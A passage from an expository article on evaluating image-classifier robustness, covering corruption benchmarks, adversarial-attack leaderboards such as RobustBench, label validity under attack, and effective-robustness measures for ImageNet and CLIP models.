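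Where full relabellings exist, researchers can limit a test set built from model failures to images with confirmed labels. Guo screened for validation images that at least 50 of his 66 models got wrong, which left 5,735. According to both relabellings, 444 of these images show only the recorded class. The 36 models not used in the screen averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images, 44% on the 444, and 79% on the whole validation set. The confirmed images are therefore still hard, but they make up less than 8% of the screened set. The models also rank somewhat differently on them than on the full screened set, with one model moving eight places.

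## Studies that alter the images

Replications and failure screens change which photographs a test set contains. Researchers can also alter the photographs in an existing test set, for example by adding fog or adjusting pixels to mislead a particular model. This gives them more control over the shift, because they can compare every altered image with its original. But the scores depend on which alterations they choose, how they average the results, and whether the altered images still match their labels.

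### Averaging over corruptions

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. Another four imitate outdoor conditions (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and the last four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 corruptions but allow training on other distortions.

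The mean corruption error divides a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's before averaging, so AlexNet's errors determine how much each corruption counts. Here is an invented example with two corruptions and one severity level.

| Model | Error on noise | Error on brightness | Plain average | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 70.8% |
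| Model B | 72% | 20% | 46% | 65.0% |

Model A makes fewer errors on average, but model B has the better mean corruption error, which divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's. AlexNet does fairly well on brightness, so a point of error there counts more than twice as much as a point on noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the score would be a plain average of the error rates, and model A would have the better score.

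*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards that rank models on corrupted images by plain average accuracy. Small technical choices can affect these rankings. In May 2022, RobustBench corrected how it resized ImageNet-C images, and the top two entries changed places.

The choice of corruptions can also reverse a ranking. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, a version of the network VGG-19 has a mean corruption error of 81.6%, better than ResNet-18's 84.7%. On the four digital corruptions alone, ResNet-18 is slightly ahead, with 83.3% against 84.0%, mostly because it has lower error on pixelation and stretching. It beats VGG-19 on only one of the other 13 corruptions.

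Hendrycks and Dietterich also propose a relative version of the score, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. But they found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets on the relative measure. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images largely because they made fewer mistakes on all images.

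### Training on similar distortions

Many methods that score well on ImageNet-C use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. Researchers leave the 15 test corruptions out of training, but an augmentation can still resemble one of them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. Overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred, and networks trained on such pictures did much better on motion blur than networks trained on clean ones. Changing the colours of the training images didn't help with motion blur.

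To measure the resemblance, they take a network trained without any special augmentation and record the activity of its last hidden layer. They apply an alteration to 100 images, subtract the activity for the unaltered images, and average the differences. This gives a list of numbers, f, that describes what the alteration does. They then compute the distance between the average f of a corruption and the closest of 100,000 samples from an augmentation method:

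minimal sample distance = min over samples a of ‖ f(a) − average f(corruption) ‖

The measure uses the closest sample because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of its training images were noisy. A distance between averages would have grown steadily as the share of noisy images fell, so it would have predicted the error badly.

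Mintun and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, not including brightness, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models trained with schemes closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it.

They then built a new test set, ImageNet-C-bar. They started with 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and checkerboard patterns, and kept the ten most unlike those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both sets, and fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation results. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 and how much each method lowered them.

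| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
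| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, lost almost all of its gain. On ImageNet-C it matched AugMix and beat AutoAugment by 5.7 points, but on the new set it did worse than both. The broader methods, which combine many kinds of alteration, kept more of their gains.

The new set does not seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, including one trained on a very large collection of weakly labelled images. Error on the new set was two to three points lower for three of them, unchanged for one, and about a point higher for the other.

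The exact losses depend on which new corruptions are included. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would both be within 0.2 points of ordinary training. The set's makers chose the corruptions least like ImageNet-C. Augmentation would probably keep more of its gains on a random selection, because some of those corruptions would resemble the old ones. Similarity to the corruptions does not fully explain the losses, however. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of artworks, looks unlike any of the corruptions, but it lost two thirds of its gain.

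Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions as one would other data, using one group to develop methods and a dissimilar group for the final test. Their finding might also help explain the mixed evidence on real photographs. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicts little about robustness to natural ones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that models rank similarly on simulated and real blur. Simulated corruptions may be informative only about real ones that look like them. For web-scale models, *LAION-C* points out, most of ImageNet-C is hardly a shift, because their training images already include blur and compression artefacts.

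### Shifts of increasing strength

ImageNet-C varies the strength of simple distortions. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) does the same for shifts that are harder to simulate with a formula, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style. The researchers trained a small add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion for each combination of class and shift. Increasing the add-on's weight makes the snow heavier while keeping the layout mostly the same. The benchmark has 192,168 images covering 14 shifts and 100 ImageNet classes, at strengths from 0 (no shift) to 2.5.

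Model rankings can change as the shifts get stronger. Averaged over all the shifts, the small convolutional network ConvNeXt-T falls from 92% accuracy at strength 0 to 77% at 2.5, while a large CLIP model falls only from 87% to 82%. Their average accuracies over the six strengths are almost the same, 87% and 86%, even though ConvNeXt-T is five points ahead at strength 0 and five points behind at 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues also found that rankings on ImageNet-C changed when they varied the strength of its contrast corruption.

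Studies that alter the images record a failure point for each image, which is the weakest alteration at which a model gets it wrong. Suppose a study alters an image at five strengths, numbered from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). Model A is right at the three weakest and wrong at the other two, so its accuracy is 60% and its failure point is 4. Model B is wrong only at strength 2, so its accuracy is 80% but its failure point is 2. Model B therefore has the higher average accuracy even though it first fails at a weaker alteration than model A.

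This reversal can happen only if a model misclassifies an image at one strength and then classifies it correctly at a higher one. Otherwise, average accuracy would depend only on how many strengths came before the first mistake, and it would rank models the same way as the average failure point. Such recoveries do occur, as when one CLIP model's accuracy rises from 87% with no shift to 88% at strength 0.5.

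The spread of failure points is useful even without recoveries. Failures build up gradually as snow gets heavier, but under the cartoon style most occur around strength 1.5. A user who expects only mild shifts can look at just the failures below a chosen strength, which an average does not allow.

Generated images also bring a new source of label error. An image generator set to add more and more snow to a picture of a fox may no longer produce a recognisable fox, whereas a blur filter can hide the fox but will rarely turn it into something else. Dünkel and colleagues studied this in snow and cartoon images, combining automatic checks with judgments by 14 graduate students. Of the images that showed the right class before any shift, by their count 98% still clearly showed it at shift strength 1, 84% at strength 2 and 71% at strength 2.5. Without filtering, the benchmark would count the generator's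 mistakes as model errors, most often at the strengths where models appear weakest.

They therefore built a filter from four similarity scores. Two compare the image with a description of the class, and two compare it with the unshifted version of the same image. The filter discards an image if at least two of the scores are too low. On the hand-labelled images, it caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly discarded 12% of those that still did. An earlier method based only on CLIP's text matching caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%, many of them hard images that a robustness test should keep.

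Human checkers looked at a random sample of 300 images from the finished benchmark and found three that did not show their class, a rate of 1% (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 3%). The rate could be higher at the strongest shifts. The filter may also favour some models. It avoids networks trained on ImageNet, but it uses CLIP and DINOv2, and the study tests versions of both.

Scoring by a single label is also a problem here. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the sudden failures on cartoons may come from models predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class. That label describes the altered image reasonably well, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

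### Bounded attacks

Corruption tests measure how well a model handles typical image damage. An adversarial attack instead searches for a change that makes a particular model fail. Researchers limit the size of the change so that the picture stays recognisable, and a change within this limit is called a bounded perturbation.

The most common limit applies to each pixel separately. A digital image is a list of colour values, usually from 0 to 255, and a limit of 8/255 means that the attack may raise or lower each value by at most 8. In symbols, an attack may add a perturbation δ to an image x if

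max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. Another common rule limits the total size of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²), so that an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, because there are too many perturbations to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 8 levels, it can take as many as 17 values. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might break more images. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 30 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack might break 15 more, which would lower the figure to 45%.

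Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by rounding the input so that small changes have no effect, or by adding randomness. The attack then fails, even though altered images within the limit may still fool the model. Even a strong attack can give inflated robustness figures if it never changes, because researchers can adjust a defence until it beats that attack.

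Croce and colleagues tested every model with the same demanding set of attacks, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier ones. Three of the attacks use gradients, the fourth uses only the model's outputs, and none needs tuning by hand. For almost all the models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the accuracy under attack reported in the model's original paper.

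On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have standard accuracies of around 90% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. An ordinary network with no defence has a robust accuracy of 0%.

### How RobustBench sets the rules

RobustBench fixes the attack and how much it can change each colour value, which is at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to covering every defence.

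RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack by default. AutoAttack flags its own result if it looks unreliable, and outside researchers can submit attacks designed for a particular defence. RobustBench ranks each model by its lowest known accuracy under attack. Of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a lower accuracy under another attack than under AutoAttack. The difference is less than half a percentage point for 12 of them, but between 2 and 11 points for the other four.

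Two of those four use MeanSparse, an operation that researchers add to an already robust network. It seemed to improve the leading models until researchers tested them with an attack that replaces MeanSparse with a smoother approximation when computing gradients.

| Test set | Robust accuracy of the original model | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, further attack |
|---|---|---|---|
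| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, an apparent gain of one or two points became a loss. The table shows that AutoAttack's figures are too imprecise to establish differences this small for new kinds of defence. It does not prove that MeanSparse makes models less robust, because the original models could also lose accuracy under better attacks.

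RobustBench's current leader on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. Its leader on CIFAR-100 has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. For ImageNet, the best robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is 62.12%, from a model that also uses MeanSparse. This figure may be too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack and therefore ranks the 75.28% model first on CIFAR-10, whereas RobustBench ranks it second.

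Bunzel says the newest entries date from 2024. The ImageNet list appears to be missing at least one stronger result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training on the web collection DataComp-1B.

Ranking by robust accuracy also does not show how much a defence lowers standard accuracy. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, and found that the robust models' standard accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. The difference may partly reflect other changes in training, since Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources.

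### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Croce and colleagues took their perturbation limits from earlier researchers, who had chosen them for that reason. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked the assumption on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using the model that now leads the list.

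Under AutoAttack, that model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions of those 2,629 images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions. Human accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, about 25% lower than on the originals.

Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would get all of the other 7,371 images right, since the model had. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked set. The true figure could be lower, because nobody tested people on those images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the result does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

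The team counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer showed their labelled class. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the 727, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, apparently because the attack had added something that looked like another class.

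If a picture labelled "horse" now looks like a deer, a model that answers "deer" loses a point for describing it correctly. A classifier that always named what people see would miss all 727 images and score at most 92.7%. Leaving them out changes the leading model's score as follows:

7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

The estimated human score rises to 96.46% on the same basis, which leaves a gap of about 17 points between the model and people. Invalid images therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

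The correction somewhat favors the model because the team checked only its errors for invalid images. Some of the 7,371 images counted as correct may also be invalid because they no longer show the original class. The effect is probably small. If 500 were invalid, the corrected score would be 78.3% instead of 79.5%.

The attack may not be responsible for all 727 invalid images. The model's standard accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies about 630 images before any attack, and these are included in the 2,629 errors. People also got more than a tenth of the 2,629 original images wrong, so some were unclear or mislabelled to begin with. The judgments come from three people who worked on the study, and a larger group might judge some images differently.

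Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many models of different sizes and projected how robust accuracy would grow with more computing power and better training data. The projection levels off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy. They take this as evidence that invalid images limit the score. The agreement is suggestive, but the projection extends far beyond any model they trained. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model.

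The invalid images would be hard to remove from the benchmark permanently, because an attack produces different images for each model. A picture that stays valid when one network is attacked may become invalid with another. Earlier experiments cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations made against robust networks fool people more easily than those made against ordinary ones. The labels on attacked images are therefore likely to become less reliable as models improve.

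## Comparisons of many models on standard and shifted test sets

A model's score on a shifted test set depends partly on how well it classifies images in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 |

Suppose model B is ten points more accurate than model A on ordinary images but only one point more accurate on shifted ones. B ranks first by shifted accuracy, but Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. The same difficulty arises in real comparisons. On CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues found that larger models did better under snow and style changes, but partly because they had higher standard accuracy.

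More accurate models usually lose fewer points on the shifted set, so comparing drops in accuracy is not enough either. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how well a model with a given standard accuracy would normally do on the shifted set.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues get that estimate by testing many models on both sets and fitting a line through the results. They first convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 80% to 90% raises the logit by 0.81, and going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75. The two steps are nearly equal because each halves the number of errors. On this scale the results fall close to a straight line:

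logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w × logit(standard accuracy) + b

They choose w and b to fit "standard models", meaning those trained only on ImageNet's 1,000-class training set and without any method aimed at robustness. The fitted line is the baseline, and a model's effective robustness is its distance above or below it:

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy

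To illustrate the calculation for models A and B, we can use invented values of 0.9 for w and −0.5 for b.

| Model | Logit of standard accuracy | Logit from the baseline | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | 0.748 | 67.9% | 75% | +7.1 |
| B | 2.197 | 1.478 | 81.4% | 76% | −5.4 |

The baseline also corrects for some flaws in the test set. ImageNetV2 was harder than intended, which lowered the scores of all models, including the baseline models. Flaws that affect all models in much the same way therefore have little effect on effective robustness, but flaws that affect some kinds of model more than others, such as ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels, still distort it.

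Effective robustness can rise even when a method makes a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change a method produces in a model's shifted accuracy. The table shows three hypothetical methods, each applied to a model that starts exactly on the baseline, with 80% standard and 67.9% shifted accuracy.

| Method | Standard accuracy afterwards | Shifted accuracy afterwards | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
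|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.4% | 0 | +13.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | +8.4 | −12.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 75% | +7.1 | +7.1 |

Method 1 produces a better classifier, but its accuracy on shifted images rises only as much as its standard accuracy predicts. Method 2 moves the model above the baseline by lowering its accuracy on both test sets, so the resulting model is not useful. Only method 3 raises shifted accuracy by more than the change in standard accuracy predicts. A useful robustness method therefore needs both measures to be positive.

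Some real models behave like Method 2. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network on ImageNet-R that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to cause errors. Its error rate was 43.5 points higher on renditions than on ordinary pictures of the same classes, compared with 56.0 points higher for a standard ResNet-50. But the adversarially trained network made more errors on the renditions, at 68.6% against 63.9%. Its gap was smaller because its error rate on ordinary pictures was 25.1%, compared with 7.9% for the ResNet-50.

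### The 2020 study of 204 models

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, about a hundred times as many evaluations as any earlier study. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's usual training set. Most conditions were synthetic, with corruptions at several severities and several kinds of attack. The natural ones included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust).

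Standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. The fit is usually measured by r², which is 1 when every model lies on the line. Rounded to two decimals, r² was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for both ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust fit is probably looser because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and because both video sets are small, with 2,530 images in YTBB-Robust and 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The trend for ImageNet-A bends at ResNet-50, so its baseline needs two lines.

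Most robustness methods left models on or near the line for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The main exception was training on more data, but its effect was uneven, as these ImageNetV2 results show.

| Model | Training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 85.1% | +1.5 |
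| Noisy Student | ImageNet and 300 million Google images | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google images | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| BiT ResNet-101x3 | Full ImageNet database, then the 1,000 classes | 84.8% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | ImageNet, with heavy augmentation | 75.8% | −0.1 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet only | 69.8% | +1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 76.1% | −0.8 |

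Noisy Student and the ResNet-101 both used Google's collection of 300 million images, but Noisy Student is above the line and the ResNet-101 is slightly below it. The gains are also small. Noisy Student's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its standard accuracy. GoogLeNet, an older network with no extra data and no robustness method, is about as far above the line. A one-point advantage is therefore within the ordinary scatter of standard models, and only the larger values in the table suggest a real difference.

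Taori and colleagues concluded that most robustness methods of the time added little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Several of the methods raised accuracy on new photographs, but by about as much as on the old ones.

### Do gains on altered images carry over to photographs?

Researchers often test new methods on corrupted or attacked images because these are easy to produce. Such tests would be a good substitute for tests on new photographs if models with high effective robustness on one also had it on the other. For models outside the baseline, Taori and colleagues computed the correlation between results on the two kinds of test, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation. They measured robustness to attacks by the average loss of accuracy.

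| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption results | Correlation with attack results |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A model's accuracy on corrupted images is a weak predictor of its accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, and its accuracy under adversarial attack does not predict it at all. For example, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but its accuracy on ImageNetV2 was almost exactly what its accuracy on the standard test set predicted.

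Averages over many corruptions can hide a useful one, so the team also looked at each separately. Robustness to brightness changes had one of the higher correlations with robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56. But training a network on brightened images gave it no effective robustness on that test set (−0.3), so the correlation doesn't mean that such training helps. The correlation also depended on how the brightened images were made. It fell to 0.34 when the team generated them in memory with its own code instead of using the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed. For ObjectNet, it fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

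Earlier researchers reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video frames and accuracy on images with altered colours, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 after controlling for standard accuracy. More accurate models do better on both kinds of image, which creates a correlation even if neither kind of robustness leads to the other. The two studies also prepared their video data differently, which may also explain part of the difference. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only one point of accuracy when the saturation of test images changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. But on video it lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary network, which lost 19.

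### Video frames and renditions

The video sets also provide the best evidence that robustness to attacks can carry over to real images. Besides scoring single frames, Taori and colleagues ran a stricter test, which a model passed only if it classified every frame correctly in a group of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people. The baseline for this test predicted a model's score from its score on the central frames.

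Adversarially trained models exceeded this baseline by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. The correlation between attack results and effective robustness was also much higher than for new photographs, at 0.84 and 0.70. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes across the picture, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such changes.

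The training lowers accuracy so much, however, that it usually brings no benefit in practice. Among versions of ResNet-50, average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust, so the ordinary network was on average better at giving correct answers throughout a video. Noisy Student was an exception, with high accuracy as well as effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points.

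Results on ImageNet-R are stronger evidence against the general claim that synthetic training does not help with natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in several ways and compared its errors on renditions and on ordinary images of the same 200 classes.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary images | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretraining on the full ImageNet database | 7.0% | 62.8% |
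| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points while leaving the error on ordinary images almost unchanged, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues added the same model to their collection and measured an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. They also found that one adversarially trained network, with extra layers for removing noise from its internal features, had both high effective robustness (+22.7) and positive relative robustness (+5.7) on the same test set.

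Hendrycks and colleagues presented their result as clear evidence against the view that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. The result does refute that general view, but it is compatible with most of what the larger study reported. The same augmentation gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It also did little for photographs of shopfronts in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, where error rates roughly doubled for shops in France whichever augmentation they used. DeepAugment and style transfer change the texture of training images, so they could plausibly help with renditions, which differ from photographs largely in texture, but French shopfronts differ in architecture and design.

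The choice of natural test sets therefore affects the conclusion. A study using only ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet would find that augmentation does not help with natural shifts, while one using only ImageNet-R would find that it helps a lot.

### Web-scale models rise above the trend

The gains in the 2020 study were small compared with those of CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and tested it as a zero-shot classifier, which matches pictures to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. All the zero-shot CLIP models were far above the ImageNet trend on seven natural test sets, and they shrank the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) reported a typical drop on ImageNetV2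 of about 12 points for ImageNet-trained models and 6 for CLIP. They traced the difference to the training images.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that zero-shot CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard models on all the natural-shift test sets, and higher relative robustness on all but ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other kinds of shift, they generally did no better than the standard models.

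Some of CLIP's advantage also came from its ability to use any class names. An ImageNet classifier can predict only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so researchers have to map those onto the classes of each shifted set. One of the video sets has a class for people, which ImageNet lacks, and the usual mapping counts "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Giving it each test set's own class names raised its average effective robustness by five points. This came mostly from large gains on a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's badly, so it reflects the mismatch between class lists more than any difficulty with unfamiliar images.

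Another experiment with CLIP shows that effective robustness can fall sharply while shifted accuracy barely changes. CLIP's developers trained a simple classifier on the model's existing features, using ImageNet's labels. Standard accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. On the invented baseline used for models A and B, that rise would lift the expected shifted accuracy from 63.4% to 74.8%. A model whose shifted accuracy stayed the same would therefore lose about 11 points of effective robustness.

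The change in accuracy on each test set varied with how the set was built. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. On ImageNet-A it fell by 1.9 points, on ImageNet-Sketch by 2.8, on ObjectNet by 3.8 and on ImageNet-R by 4.7. Training on ImageNet's labels apparently helped mainly with images collected and labelled the way ImageNet's were.

### Effective robustness depends on the baseline

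When nearly every model was trained on ImageNet, ImageNet-trained models were the obvious baseline and ImageNet's validation set was the obvious standard test set. Neither choice is obvious when the comparison includes models trained on web-scale data.

A model's measured effective robustness depends on which models are used as the baseline. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) fitted a single line to ImageNet-trained models, CLIP models trained on 15 million images from the LAION web collection, and models trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Relative to this line, the ImageNet-trained models averaged −5.1 points of effective robustness. They would have averaged about zero under Taori and colleagues' rule, which uses standard ImageNet models as the baseline.

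Their main objection concerns the choice of standard test set. They compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the standard set, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet-trained models and so looked more robust. With a standard set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet-trained models were mostly above the line for YFCC models and looked more robust instead.

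A model does worse on a standard test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected accuracy on the shifted set. The same actual shifted score then gives it higher effective robustness. Suppose two models both score 54% on a shifted set. The first was trained on ImageNet and scores 75% on ImageNet's test set and 55% on a web test set. The second was trained on web images and scores 55% on ImageNet's test set and 75% on the web test set. With ImageNet as the standard set, the first model loses 21 points under the shift and the second loses one. These losses swap if the web test set is the standard.

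Shi and colleagues propose using both standard sets to predict shifted accuracy:

logit(expected shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on set 2) + b

With invented weights of 0.5 each and b = −0.5, the logit is 0.5 × 1.099 + 0.5 × 0.201 − 0.5 = 0.150 for both models. That corresponds to an expected accuracy of 53.7%, so each has an effective robustness of +0.3.

To build the extra standard sets, the team searched the tags in YFCC and the captions in LAION for ImageNet class names, and kept images that matched exactly one class. It held out 50 images per class, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. Nobody checked these labels by hand. The table shows average effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

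| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only standard set | Two standard sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The apparent advantage of the LAION models disappears, and that of the YFCC models shrinks by more than two thirds. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy among 107 models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. An equation with an extra term always fits at least as well, but this improvement is too large to be explained by that alone.

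The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because Shi and colleagues fitted the equation to these same models. CLIP models that other teams trained on 400 million LAION images are a better test. Their average effective robustness fell from +22.6 to +1.3, but was still +7.5 on ImageNet-R. These models had probably trained on some of the LAION test images, because Shi and colleagues' 15 million images were a random sample of the same 400 million. That could raise the models' accuracy on the LAION test set and make their effective robustness look too low.

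Even if the numbers are right, a CLIP model trained on LAION still makes fewer mistakes on ImageNet-Sketch than an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which matters to anyone who has drawings to classify. Shi and colleagues show that the CLIP model's accuracy on the LAION set largely accounts for the difference. If that set includes drawings, comparing the model with the two-set baseline leaves out the benefit of having learned from them. That comparison is appropriate for judging whether a training method helps a model handle images unlike its training data, but less so for choosing a model to use.

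Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the result in *Interpreting CLIP* but keep ImageNet as their only standard test set, because they want to know what distinguishes models that cope well with shifts away from ImageNet. Measured this way, zero-shot CLIP models trained on web data are clearly more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

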